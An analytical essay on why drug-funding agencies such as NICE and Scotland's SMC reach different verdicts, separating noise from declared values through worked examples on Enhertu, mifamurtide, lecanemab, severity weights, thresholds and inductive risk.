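| 50% | 50% |

If two agencies have the same values but each independently departs from them on 10% of drugs, they will disagree on 18% of drugs. For noise alone to produce 40% disagreement, each would have to depart from those values on about 28% of drugs. An agency that did so would be very unreliable, so this kind of noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement in the large comparisons.

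The formula also gives the probability that one agency would contradict itself if it judged a drug twice. Repeat judgments therefore measure noise directly. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to individual experts. In the data it analyses, 102 radiologists reread some mammograms after three to nine months and typically changed 21% of their diagnoses. Solving 2p(1 − p) = 0.21 gives a p of about 12%. Thirteen clinicians who reread 300 spine X-rays changed 13% of their diagnoses, which implies a p of about 7%.

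These conversions assume that every case is equally difficult. Litvinova and colleagues found that experts were more likely to reverse themselves on cases that divided their colleagues. Suppose an agency never errs on the easy half of its drugs and errs 20% of the time on the difficult half. Its average p is still 10%, but two such agencies would disagree on 16% of drugs instead of 18%, and all the disagreements would be about difficult drugs.

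When agencies also differ in their settled views, noise can't simply be subtracted from the total. Let n be the disagreement that noise alone would produce and q the share of drugs on which the settled views differ. The observed disagreement D is then:

D = q(1 − n) + (1 − q)n

If D is 40% and n is 18%, the formula gives 34% as the share of drugs on which the agencies' settled views differ. Simply subtracting n from D gives 22%, which is too low because noise hides some disagreements as well as creating others. An agency that slips may land on the other agency's view. Out of 100 drugs, the agencies would visibly disagree on about 28 because their settled views differ and on about 12 because of noise alone. On about six more, noise would hide a real difference.

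Even then, not all of the 34% would be principled differences. Settled views can differ because of unwritten values, evidence standards or procedures, so each case would still have to pass the test.

### Why the record gives only bounds

Agencies almost never judge the same drug twice blind. When an agency reassesses a drug, the facts have usually changed. The agency also knows what it decided before, so even an unchanged verdict may reflect reluctance to admit a mistake.

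Hesselberg and colleagues consider duplicate panels the most direct way to test a panel's reliability, but usually too expensive and difficult. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has run such a test. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two independent committees reviewed 10% of the conference's 2021 submissions and disagreed on 23% of them. About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again. Two panels at an agency that funds nearly everything could likewise agree on most drugs but disagree on which few to refuse.

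Testing committee members one by one would be cheaper, but it might not show how noisy the whole committee is. Hesselberg and colleagues note that discussion can raise agreement through deference to authority, which need not make the verdict more reliable. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) also question whether a group's noise can be broken down into individual sources. They base this on a simulation in which the noise came from the environment, not from human advice.

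Without blind repeats, researchers can still put an upper limit on noise. If two agencies make errors independently, the disagreement caused by noise alone can be no greater than the total disagreement observed between them. This limit is most informative for agencies with nearly the same values. It fails if both agencies tend to make the same errors, for instance because they relied on the same company's misleading economic model, since shared errors look like agreement.

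The share of disagreements that the agencies' declared values reproduce is a rough minimum for the share that comes from values of any kind, declared or not. It is rough because a noisy verdict will sometimes match a declared value by luck. The remaining share is a rough maximum for noise, since it also includes disagreements that come from undeclared values, different readings of the evidence and procedural differences.

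AI systems are easier to test because an evaluator can give a model the same case many times without it remembering its earlier answers. But their judgments are still noisy. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), an AI judge scored identical presentations twice, and the two sets of scores had a reliability of 0.77 in one round and 0.78 in another, where 1 would be perfect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) had several AI judges score the same responses three times each. A third of the variance in their scores was noise, and 46% of that noise was variation between the same judge's repeated scores. Rerunning one model would therefore have missed about half of the noise, which appeared only when different models judged the same response.

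### Values that nobody wrote down

One objection is that unwritten values are still values. A committee might have favoured drugs for children for years, with public approval, although no manual told it to, and it would be wrong to call those verdicts random. The test can also give odd results when an agency turns a habit into a rule. If NICE's committees had already favoured dying patients before the end-of-life rule existed, the same kind of approval would have counted as unexplained one year and principled the next, even though the committees' values hadn't changed.

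The objection is right that a stable preference differs from occasion noise. Researchers can test for one by inferring a preference from half of an agency's verdicts and checking whether it predicts the other half. If it does, the agency is consistent, and calling its verdicts noise would be a mistake.

But a preference can be consistent without being legitimate. A committee might regularly favour drugs with vocal patient groups, and its verdicts alone would not show whether the public would endorse that preference or regard it as a bias. NICE's earlier statement of principles drew on a theory of fair procedure called accountability for reasonableness. Charlton explains that this theory requires an agency to publish its decisions and the grounds for them, to rely on grounds that fair-minded people would consider relevant, to allow challenges, and to ensure that it meets these conditions.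 An agency therefore needs to state its priorities so that companies and patients can challenge them.

American sentencing shows why it matters whose values are behind a disagreement. Guidelines introduced in 1984 limited judges' discretion, but they became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its previous level, and that judges were happier because they saw their individual sense of justice as the right instrument. Each judge may have had sincere and stable values, but defendants who had committed the same crime could still receive very different sentences depending on the judge, and no legislature had chosen that result.

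An unwritten preference should therefore be classed separately, as consistent but undeclared. The agency can write the preference down and submit it to the body with the authority to approve it. If that body adopts the preference, later verdicts based on it can count as principled. If the body rejects it, the agency has found a bias that it should correct.

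## How far do declared values explain the different verdicts?

Any one of several published rules could turn a refusal into an approval with the same evidence and price, but it is harder to show that one did so in a real case. Scotland accepted the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan (Enhertu) in 2023 and England refused it in 2024, after the two countries had adopted different rules for drugs of this kind. The verdicts may reflect different values, but the discounts are secret, so the prices may have differed too. The English committee also doubted the company's survival forecast.

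### Rules that can reverse a verdict

The most obvious of these rules is the threshold. NICE's has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. This was its first formal increase since NICE began in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. Ireland has used a threshold of €45,000. The Netherlands has used thresholds of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000, with the higher ones applying to diseases with a greater burden.

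A small change in the threshold affects few drugs. NICE recommends about 70 treatments a year, 91% of those it evaluates, and expects raising both ends of its threshold range by £5,000 to add three to five. That implies about 77 evaluations a year, so the increase would change between 4% and 7% of verdicts. Two agencies that differed only in this way would still agree on more than 90% of drugs. Larger differences between countries' thresholds would change more verdicts, although companies can also adjust their prices to the threshold they face.

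A severity weight makes health gains count for more when the disease is more severe. NICE introduced weights of 1.2 and 1.7 in 2022. Multiplying a drug's QALYs by 1.2 has the same effect as raising the threshold by 20%, so the English weights and the three Dutch thresholds are different ways of giving priority to more severe disease.

These weights replaced the end-of-life rule, under which NICE could accept about £50,000 per QALY. Scotland has kept end-of-life criteria, according to pharmaphorum's *Surprise Enhertu rejection follows NICE process change*. Such criteria favour people close to death, while a severity weight can also favour people who live for decades with a serious illness.

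NICE can accept a much higher threshold, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, for drugs that treat ultra-rare diseases, because it is difficult to develop drugs and gather evidence for so few patients. The April increase did not apply to this range.

The discount rate determines how much less a health gain counts when it comes later. NICE usually uses a rate of 3.5% a year, at which a QALY gained 30 years from now counts as 0.36 of a QALY today. At the 1.5% rate that NICE allows for some treatments that restore people to good health, it counts as 0.64. NICE estimates that its approach to curative treatments, such as one for the childhood cancer neuroblastoma, lets the health service pay about 10% more for them on average.

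Agencies also differ over whose costs they count. NICE includes effects on carers' health where they are relevant but leaves out lost earnings, while Dutch guidelines include costs to society as a whole. A drug that adds £60,000 to health spending and yields 1.5 QALYs has a ratio of £40,000 per QALY, above NICE's range. If the drug also prevents £12,000 of lost earnings, an agency that counts those earnings gets £32,000, which is within the range. The choice matters a great deal for diseases in which families provide much of the care, as it did in the dispute over the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab.

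### One ratio under several rules

Take an invented cancer drug that costs £45,000 per QALY before any weighting. Multiplying the QALYs by a severity weight is the same as dividing the ratio by it:

£45,000 ÷ 1.2 = £37,500 per QALY

£45,000 ÷ 1.7 ≈ £26,500 per QALY

| Severity weight | Ratio after weighting | Range until April 2026 (£20,000–£30,000) | Range since April 2026 (£25,000–£35,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
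| None | £45,000 | Above | Above |
| 1.2 | £37,500 | Above | Above |
| 1.7 | £26,500 | Within | Within |

A committee that trusted the evidence could accept the drug under either range with the higher weight, but with the lower weight the drug is too expensive for both. The unweighted £45,000 would have been within the former end-of-life limit of £50,000. At €1.15 to the pound, it is about €52,000, which is below the highest Dutch threshold but slightly above the middle one and above the Irish one.

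The change from the end-of-life rule to severity weights helped some drugs and hurt others. At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, a weight of 1.7 allows an unweighted ratio of £51,000, almost the same as the £50,000 allowed under the old rule, but a weight of 1.2 allows only £36,000. The highest ratio that NICE would accept fell by 28% for drugs that would have qualified under the old rule and now received the lower weight.

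### The trial and Scotland's acceptance

HER2 is a protein that stimulates some breast cancer cells to grow. Trastuzumab deruxtecan is a cancer-killing drug attached to an antibody that binds to HER2 and carries the drug into the cells. It was the first HER2-targeted treatment licensed for "HER2-low" tumours, which have some HER2 but too little for doctors to class them as HER2-positive.

The main evidence came from DESTINY-Breast04, a randomised trial in 557 people with HER2-low cancer that had spread or that surgeons could not remove. All had previously received chemotherapy. Two-thirds received the new drug, and the rest received chemotherapy chosen by their doctor. Median survival was 23.4 months with the drug and 16.8 months with chemotherapy, according to the Scottish Medicines Consortium's *trastuzumab deruxtecan powder for concentrate for solution for infusion (Enhertu®)* (2023).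 The hazard ratio for death was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.84), meaning the risk of dying at any given time was about 36% lower with the drug. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 9.9 months with the drug and 5.1 months with chemotherapy. Lung inflammation affected 12% of patients on the drug and 0.6% of those on chemotherapy.

Only 43% of the patients had died when researchers did this analysis, so both agencies had to rely on forecasts of long-term survival.

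At list price, treatment cost £5,820 every three weeks for a patient weighing 70 kg, or roughly £70,000 over the trial's median treatment time of 8.2 months. The company estimated a cost of £89,772 per QALY gained at that price. It assumed that hospitals would often share vials between patients to avoid waste, which Scottish clinicians thought unrealistic. Without sharing, and with Scottish figures for patients' weight and height, the estimate was £104,383.

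Even so, the Scottish Medicines Consortium accepted the drug, in advice published in December 2023. The drug met its end-of-life and "orphan equivalent" criteria. Under the latter, the Consortium treats a drug for a small group of patients like one for a rare disease. The company expected 125 eligible patients in the first year. The drug therefore qualified for a special meeting with patient groups and clinicians. The committee then concluded that the drug substantially improved life expectancy. Because of the orphan-equivalent status, the committee could also accept more uncertainty about the economics. Its acceptance depended on a confidential discount.

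### England's refusal and the dispute over severity

NICE's committee agreed that the drug extended survival. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the committee applied a severity weight of 1.2 and decided it could accept a cost-effectiveness ratio of around £30,000 per QALY, the top of the range at the time. In setting that limit, it took into account the lack of other treatments, innovation, and benefits that the QALY might miss, such as effects on body image. Even after the weight and the discounts, the committee's preferred estimates of the ratio were "considerably higher" than the limit.

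Scotland and England handled the drug's effects on work differently. People at the Scottish meeting said the drug might allow some patients to keep working and caring for dependants. In England, stakeholders pointed out that many patients were of working age and cared for children or older relatives, but NICE's rules exclude financial effects and effects on work. The Scottish committee did not publish how much weight it gave this point, so how much it affected the decision is unclear.

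To set the English severity weight, analysts estimate how many QALYs people of the same age and sex would have without the disease, then subtract the number that patients can expect with current treatment. The result is the absolute shortfall. Dividing it by the QALYs without the disease gives the proportional shortfall. Under the 2022 rules, a drug received a weight of 1.2 if the absolute shortfall was at least 12 QALYs or the proportional shortfall was at least 85%, and 1.7 if they were at least 18 QALYs or 95%, respectively.

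Suppose patients would have 14 more QALYs without the disease and can expect one with chemotherapy. They lose 13 QALYs, or 93%, so the weight is 1.2. The loss would reach 95% only if they could expect no more than 0.7 QALYs, which is one year at a quality of 0.7. A disease that kills most patients within two years can therefore miss the highest class if existing treatment gives them slightly more than 0.7 QALYs.

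Pharmaphorum's *NICE blocks Enhertu use after pricing talks break down* reports that Enhertu's makers, Daiichi Sankyo and AstraZeneca, objected that NICE had wrongly classed the disease as medium severity. AstraZeneca's UK president blamed "the rigid application of a flawed methodology". But NICE records that the company's own shortfall estimates also led to a weight of 1.2. The dispute was therefore about where NICE had drawn the lines between severity classes, not about its arithmetic.

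NICE defended the method mainly with approval rates. When it published the final refusal, it reported that 17 of the 22 appraisals using the new weights (77%) had led to a recommendation. After further price talks failed, it reported a rate of 84.4%, compared with 82.7% under the end-of-life rule. For advanced cancer drugs overall, it reported 81% under the new methods and 69% before. NICE had also recommended talazoparib, another drug for advanced breast cancer, through the same process.

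These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that the new method is harsher on cancer drugs in general, but they do not show that 1.2 is the right weight for this disease. Approval rates also depend on prices, so the rate could stay the same under a stricter rule if companies cut their prices to satisfy it.

NICE's better argument is that the new weights can help people with cystic fibrosis or hepatitis D, who would not have qualified under the end-of-life rule. NICE adopted the weights after a public consultation, aiming to give extra weight to a wider range of treatments. Someone may disagree with that choice, but NICE had declared this value before it considered Enhertu for HER2-low cancer.

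### Why the rules may not explain the gap

The parties gave different explanations for the refusal. The companies blamed the severity class. Breast Cancer Now's *We respond to the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold changing* blamed low thresholds. NICE blamed the price, as did the Department of Health and Social Care's *Enhertu* (2024), which added that Scotland had used its own methodology. All of them could be right, because a drug passes when:

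extra cost ÷ (extra QALYs × severity weight) ≤ threshold

A large enough change in any of the four terms would have reversed the verdict. One of them, the extra QALYs, depended on the survival forecast. The company assumed that the drug's survival benefit would last more than ten years. The committee found this implausible because almost all patients would have stopped treatment and seen their cancer progress long before then, so it chose a less optimistic forecast.

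According to NICE, the ratio was below £30,000 with the company's assumptions, the discounts and the weight of 1.2. England's severity weight was therefore compatible with either verdict, and led to a refusal only when combined with the committee's own assumptions. The assumptions that affected the ratio most were about survival and about patients' quality of life after their cancer progressed. The committee largely accepted the company's figures on quality of life.

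The Scottish calculations give an idea of the size of this effect. When analysts replaced the company's survival curve with a more pessimistic one, the list-price ratio rose from £89,772 to £127,972, an increase of 43%. Lowering a severity weight from 1.7 to 1.2 raises a ratio by 42%. A choice between two survival curves can thus matter as much as the entire dispute over the severity class. (The curve that NICE's committee preferred was less pessimistic than the one in this Scottish calculation, so its effect was probably smaller.)

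Price is the other confounder, because both agencies considered confidential discounts and outsiders cannot tell whether they judged the drug at the same price. The table starts from the Scottish list-price ratio and shows how far the price would have to fall under different English rules, assuming that the extra cost of treatment falls in proportion to the price.

| English rule | Highest ratio allowed before weighting | Price cut needed |
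|---|---|---|
| Former end-of-life rule | £50,000 | 44% |
| Weight of 1.7, threshold of £30,000 | £51,000 | 43% |
| Weight of 1.2, threshold of £30,000 | £36,000 | 60% |
| Weight of 1.2, threshold of £35,000 | £42,000 | 53% |

If the price cut was 50%, the drug would have passed under the old end-of-life rule but failed in 2024 with a severity weight of 1.2, so the rule change would explain the refusal. The drug would have failed under both rules at 40% and passed under both at 65%. If Scotland obtained a 65% cut and England 50%, the difference in price would be enough to explain the different verdicts, even if both countries had used the English severity weight.

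England's former rule is only a rough substitute for Scotland's, because the Scottish advice gives no maximum ratio, and the percentages would change with the committee's survival forecast. But the calculation shows why a published rule and a matching verdict are not enough to establish that the rule explains the verdict. Both countries had declared their rules in advance, as a principled difference requires, but nobody without access to the prices can check whether those rules produce both verdicts from the same facts.

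When England refused the drug, Canada and 13 European countries besides Scotland were paying for it, according to pharmaphorum. They may have given more weight to patients near the end of life, obtained better prices, or asked a different question, as Germany does. Their decisions therefore do not show whether declared values explain the different verdicts.

### England changes its verdict

In September 2026, NICE recommended the drug for HER2-low cancer after all. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) links the decision to the higher threshold and to a new way of scoring quality of life, which took effect in August.

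The scoring starts with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire in which people rate five aspects of their health on five levels. A value set based on the public's judgements then converts the answers into a single quality score. Canada, France, the Netherlands and Spain had already adopted national value sets for this questionnaire, according to NICE.

The new UK value set generally makes treatments that extend life more cost-effective and those that improve only its quality less so. This could happen if the new set gives poor health a higher score. Suppose the score for a state of poor health rises from 0.5 to 0.6. An extra year in that state is then worth 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, but a drug that lifts a patient from that state to 0.8 for a year gains 0.2 QALYs instead of 0.3.

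The higher threshold helped too. If the severity weight was still 1.2, the highest ratio allowed before weighting rose from £36,000 to £42,000, still less than the old end-of-life rule would have allowed. The price may also have changed. Woolcott (2026), in *Enhertu*, mentions negotiations over discounts but gives no terms, so we cannot tell whether the new rules alone would have been enough.

At least part of the reversal probably reflects a change in declared values rather than noise. The higher threshold is a declared value, even though the government adopted it as part of a trade arrangement with the United States.

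NICE does not routinely reopen past refusals, so a drug it refused in 2025 at £33,000 per QALY might remain unavailable even if the change allows a similar drug with the same cost per QALY to gain approval in 2026. A company can request a new appraisal if it has a good reason, such as significant new evidence. Anyone inferring NICE's values from its record, including an AI advisor, has to match each verdict to the rules in force at the time.

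### How well stated criteria predict NICE's decisions

One case cannot show how often declared values determine verdicts. Regression studies can help because they test which features of a drug predict decisions across many appraisals.

Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2015) modelled NICE's decisions up to the end of 2011 in *The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*. The cost-effectiveness ratio alone correctly predicted 82% of decisions, and few other factors were statistically significant. In the model that predicted best, a drug's chance of refusal was 25% at £27,000 per QALY, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000.

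So the ratio mattered greatly, but NICE did not treat £30,000 as a firm limit. Dakin and colleagues suggest that it may also have considered factors that are hard to quantify. NICE's end-of-life rule, introduced in 2009, could explain some of the later approvals at high ratios.

The model estimated the effect of the ratio from the decisions themselves, not from declared policy, so the 82% of decisions it predicted correctly were not necessarily principled. The other 18% could include declared exceptions, unwritten preferences and noise. Prediction accuracy is also less impressive when most verdicts are the same. NICE now recommends 91% of treatments, so someone who always predicted "yes" would be right 91% of the time but would miss every refusal.

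Cerri, Knapp and Fernández (2014) looked for a wider range of influences in *Decision making by NICE*. They collected 32 variables on 118 technologies that NICE appraised between 2004 and 2009. NICE had recommended 27%, restricted 58% and refused 14%. Four variables were associated with the outcome:

- whether trials had shown a statistically significant advantage over an appropriate comparator on their main measure
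- the cost-effectiveness ratio
- the number of drugs that NICE considered in the same appraisal
- the year of the appraisal

The ratio and the trial result are the kind of criteria NICE says it uses. The number of drugs in an appraisal is harder to justify as a value, since a patient's claim to treatment should not depend on how NICE groups its work. But it may stand for something relevant, such as having several similar drugs to choose from. The statistical test was lenient, with a cut-off of p ≤ 0.10. If none of 32 variables had any real effect, about three would still pass by chance on average.

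Both studies cover decisions made before NICE introduced severity weights, so their numbers may not apply to current decisions. They still suggest that NICE's stated criteria explain much of its past decision-making, though there is a wide middle range in which the cost-effectiveness ratio doesn't determine the result.

### Whether the policy is coherent enough

Charlton and DiStefano found tension between NICE's concern for innovation and its other commitments. They treat coherence as one of the things an agency needs to justify its decisions morally.

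The Enhertu appraisal shows how such commitments can leave room for judgement within an otherwise precise method. The company and the external reviewers used a formula to calculate the severity weight and arrived at the same figure. But the committee had no formula for valuing innovation, unmet need or uncertainty. It considered them together and settled on an acceptable ratio of around £30,000. Another committee could have given more weight to the uncertainty, settled on £25,000, and still followed NICE's policy.

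NICE's policy is therefore coherent enough to settle cases far from the threshold, but not all those close to it. The choice between a £25,000 and a £30,000 threshold made no difference to Enhertu in 2024, because the committee's cost-effectiveness ratios were well above both, but it would have decided the verdict for a drug at £28,000 per QALY.

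## Do agencies read the same trial differently because of facts or values?

In the Enhertu appraisals, the choice between two survival curves could matter as much as the whole dispute over severity, and no declared value determined which curve the committees should use. Some disagreements like this are factual. Others look factual but depend on how much proof an agency demands, which depends partly on which mistake it would rather avoid. Still others seem to follow no settled rule.

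### Different doubts about the same trials

Nicod (2016), in *Why do health technology assessment coverage recommendations for the same drugs differ*, compared how NICE, Scotland's SMC, Sweden's TLV and France's HAS reasoned about ten drugs for rare diseases. Nicod read 35 sets of published reports (TLV had assessed only five of the drugs) and recorded what evidence each agency considered, how it interpreted that evidence, and what influenced the verdict. The agencies considered the same main trials, but six of the ten drugs received diverging verdicts. By a stricter count it would be seven. England and Scotland refused ofatumumab and France reimbursed it at a reduced rate, but Nicod treated these verdicts as similar.

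The reports contained 124 separate concerns about the clinical evidence, such as a trial that was too short or patients who differed from those the agency served. Only 18 of these concerns (15%) appeared in every agency's reports. Agreement between pairs of agencies on which concerns to raise was close to or below what chance would produce (kappa −0.30 to 0.08).

Part of this result comes from the method. Nicod could list a concern only if at least one agency had written it down, so doubts that all the agencies had considered and dismissed could not count as agreement. If the list came from only two agencies, no concern could be missing from both reports, and kappa could never be above zero, however much the reports overlapped. Adding other agencies' concerns reduces this bias but does not remove it. Even so, an overlap of 15% is low for agencies reading the same trials.

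The agencies also differed in how often they treated a concern as resolved, for example because clinical experts thought a risk was small or because the disease was too rare for a larger trial.

| Agency | Concerns raised | Share resolved | Drugs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NICE (England)** | 68 | 51% | 6 of 10 |
| **SMC (Scotland)** | 60 | 12% | 6 of 10 |
| **TLV (Sweden)** | 21 | 47% | 5 of 5 |
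| **HAS (France)** | 44 | 5% | 9 of 10 |

Agencies that resolved more concerns did not necessarily accept more drugs. HAS resolved almost none and accepted nine of the ten drugs, perhaps because it could respond to weak evidence with a low rating instead of a refusal. The share of concerns each agency resolved may also reflect how it writes its reports. Nicod had to assume that the reports gave the main reasons for each verdict, and an agency that describes its committee's discussion at length will probably record more of the ways it resolved concerns.

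Nicod suggests that agencies have their own "risk preferences", a tendency to worry about particular kinds of problem. For instance, NICE seemed more concerned than HAS about whether trial patients resembled its own patients, while HAS seemed more concerned about how patients would receive the treatment. But the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.40, which means that differences at least this large would appear about 40% of the time even if the agencies had no such preferences. Nicod mistakenly reports that the test rejected this possibility.

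The agencies differed much more clearly in which features of a disease they valued (p = 0.0008). NICE more often mentioned existing treatments and the effect on people around the patient, the SMC rarity, and HAS the nature of the condition. The SMC's emphasis matches its stated leniency towards drugs for rare diseases.

These agencies therefore had recognisable priorities among diseases, but their doubts about trials varied from drug to drug with no clear national pattern. That looks more like noise than like each agency applying a consistent standard of evidence. But the test covered only ten drugs, so it could easily have missed a real pattern.

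### Mifamurtide and trabectedin

England, Scotland and Sweden accepted mifamurtide, a drug for the bone cancer osteosarcoma. France rated its benefit insufficient and refused to reimburse it, which France rarely does. Nicod's account makes it possible to follow the four agencies through the case:

1. **The measure of benefit.** NICE focused on overall survival, while the other three focused on how long patients lived before the cancer progressed. This does not explain the refusal, because Scotland and Sweden used the same measure as France and accepted the drug.
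2. **A safety question.** All four agencies considered whether mifamurtide might interact with other treatments. Clinical experts in England and Scotland thought the risk was minimal, and longer-term data satisfied TLV. HAS cited another study and remained concerned.
3. **Cost.** NICE and the SMC applied a lower discount rate to future costs and benefits. TLV accepted a high ratio because the disease was severe. HAS did not assess cost-effectiveness for new drugs at the time.
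4. **Access before the verdict.** France had supplied eight of the ten drugs under a temporary authorisation scheme that required continued data collection, but mifamurtide was not among them. Nicod thinks this scheme may have made France more willing to accept uncertainty.

The discount rate and the priority for severe disease helped the drug in three countries, but they affected a judgment about cost that France did not make. The French refusal seems to have depended more on the interaction, which is a matter of fact. The refusal cannot be reproduced from declared values, because they do not determine whether a committee should believe its experts or another study.

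An agency's view of a trial does not always determine whether a drug is reimbursed, as the case of trabectedin, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, shows. Its main trial compared two doses and had no group on standard care. NICE and Scotland's SMC accepted this design because the disease was rare and the drug still investigational, and NICE also used patient registry data as a substitute for a comparison group. France's HAS did not accept the design, yet France reimbursed trabectedin at 65%, with the lowest rating for added value, while Scotland refused it.

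### Two ratings of clinical benefit

Costs complicate comparisons of this kind. In *How Do the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review's Assessments*, DiStefano, Pearson and colleagues left them out by comparing only ratings of clinical benefit. They matched ratings by the Institute, a US organisation that assesses the value of drugs, with ratings by Germany's G-BA for the same indication, patient group and comparator. They also adjusted the scale for translating between the two systems to account for how certain the G-BA was.

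Researchers found 15 matched pairs. Where the two organisations had similar evidence, their ratings never agreed. The organisations differed over safety, study design, and whether the results applied to patients outside the trial. In four cases, the G-BA rejected the available evidence as unsuitable.

DiStefano and colleagues conclude that assessments of clinical effectiveness contain value judgements. Their result rules out price and thresholds as explanations, but it does not show that values explain the whole difference. Two assessors can disagree about whether a result applies to older patients because they make different predictions, and the number of agreements also depends on how the researchers matched the two scales. The G-BA's rejections are better evidence for their conclusion, because an agency that sets aside an imperfect trial has chosen to risk missing a benefit rather than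 credit one that may not exist.

### How much proof is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general argument of this kind in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He argued that people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

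A simple model shows how this could divide two agencies that agree about the facts. Let p be the probability that a drug works well enough to deserve funding. Funding is the better choice when the expected harm of wrongly refusing is greater than the expected harm of wrongly funding:

p × harm of wrongly refusing > (1 − p) × harm of wrongly funding

The agency should therefore fund the drug only if:

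p > harm of wrongly funding ÷ (harm of wrongly funding + harm of wrongly refusing)

An agency that considers wrongly funding a drug and wrongly refusing it equally bad should fund the drug if the probability that it is worth funding is above 50%. An agency that considers wrongful funding three times as bad needs a probability above 75%. If both agencies put the probability at 60%, the first funds the drug and the second refuses it.

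Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. In the example, one team of assessors could report 60% to both agencies, and each agency could apply its own cut-off. This is the idea behind separating assessment from appraisal. NICE tells committees in its manual to consider how likely a decision error is and how it would affect patients and the health service, which openly places the value judgement in the appraisal.

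Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that 60% is the right figure. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, added that scientists face the same choice long before they calculate a probability. In one of her examples, pathologists examined slides of rat livers, some of them ambiguous, to find out whether dioxins cause cancer. A pathologist risks overstating the danger by counting doubtful cases as tumours, or understating it by leaving them out, and readers cannot tell from the final figures which choice the pathologist made.

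### Surrogate endpoints as a test

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, as a blood count does for the risk of serious bleeding. In Nicod's sample, trials for 80% of the drugs used surrogates as the main measure. Research had validated most of these surrogates, but not platelet counts for a bleeding disorder or time to progression for soft tissue sarcoma.

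Suppose a drug adds £10,000 to the cost of each patient's care and improves a surrogate endpoint. Each patient gains 0.4 QALYs if that improvement carries over to survival and nothing if it doesn't. The assessors think the two outcomes are equally likely.

| Rule for the surrogate | QALYs counted | Cost-effectiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Count the full gain | 0.4 | £25,000 per QALY |
| Count the expected gain | 0.2 | £50,000 per QALY |
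| Count nothing until someone proves the link | 0 | No ratio, because there is no gain |

A committee that sees only one of these results may take it for a fact, although the rule has largely determined the decision. Jeffrey's reply suggests a good remedy, which is to show the committee all three rows and the 50% probability. But if nobody has studied the link between the surrogate and survival, the 50% is little more than a convention that someone still has to choose.

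Imatinib, given after surgery for a gastrointestinal tumour, is a real example. NICE mainly wanted to know whether the drug extended survival, although the trial had a different main measure. The improvement in survival was not statistically significant, and NICE refused the drug. The SMC accepted the uncertainty because the disease was rare, and HAS accepted it because a trial was still under way. All three could have agreed about how likely a survival benefit was and still reached these verdicts.

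Jeffrey's reply is therefore sound advice for assessors, who should report uncertainty instead of hiding it behind a pass or a fail. But Douglas's account better describes what agencies do. An evidence standard such as "count nothing until someone proves the link" contains a value judgment even when assessors apply it, and an agency can declare that judgment by publishing the rule and its reasons.

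### Lecanemab's main trial

Lecanemab (Leqembi), made by Eisai, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In its main trial, Clarity AD, 1,795 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia received either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. The main measure was an 18-point scale of memory, judgement and everyday functioning, on which a higher score is worse.

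NICE's *Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025) reports that people on lecanemab declined by an average of 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27% less decline. The difference was 0.58 points when researchers excluded people with two copies of the gene variant APOE4, for whom the drug is not licensed. Lecanemab can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, so patients need repeated scans.

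Few people disputed these numbers, but there was disagreement about whether the difference mattered. The UK's Faculty of Public Health cited research putting the smallest important difference at 0.98 points for mild cognitive impairment and 1.63 for mild dementia. The Royal College of Psychiatrists and the Association of British Neurologists considered the effect meaningful and said it was equivalent to a delay of four to six months. Patient experts said any slowing would matter because it meant more time driving, socialising and being independent.

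The higher cut-off of 1.63 points is very demanding over 18 months, because the placebo group declined by only 1.66 points on average. A drug would have had to prevent almost all of that decline to meet it. But the Faculty's objection does not depend on the exact cut-off. The Faculty also pointed out that participants may have guessed their treatment, because 26% of those on lecanemab had infusion reactions, compared with 7% on placebo. This could have biased scores that relied on the judgement of patients and carers.

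NICE's committee decided that the effect was clinically significant but small, and that nobody knew how long it would last.

### England's refusals and the appeal

NICE refused lecanemab for the third time in June 2025. Eisai had estimated a cost of £29,706 per QALY, the external reviewers £82,719, and the committee £93,769. Because the evidence was so uncertain, the committee would have accepted only about £20,000.

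Lecanemab did not qualify for a severity weight. Even the highest weight, 1.7, would have reduced the committee's ratio only to about £55,000, well above the range NICE has used since April 2026. So the rules that might have decided the Enhertu case could not have reversed the lecanemab decision. Eisai's ratio and the committee's differed by a factor of three because the two used different assumptions in the economic model.

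One of these assumptions concerned a surrogate. Eisai linked the drug's effect after treatment stopped to the return of amyloid, which brain scans measure in centiloids. In its model, the effect began to fade when amyloid reached 30 centiloids and disappeared at 50. Amyloid returned at 2.6 centiloids a year, so the fading alone took about 7.7 years (20 ÷ 2.6). The reviewers doubted the link between amyloid and symptoms. For people who stopped after 18 months or more, they assumed that the effect began to fade a year later and was gone four years after that. The committee accepted the reviewers' approach but called it highly uncertain.

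Another assumption was the cost of giving the drug, which patients receive by infusion every two weeks. Eisai put this at £139 per infusion, based on interviews with three health professionals. The health service, NHS England, put it at £432, based on other antibody treatments. With 26 infusions a year, the difference is about £7,600 per patient.

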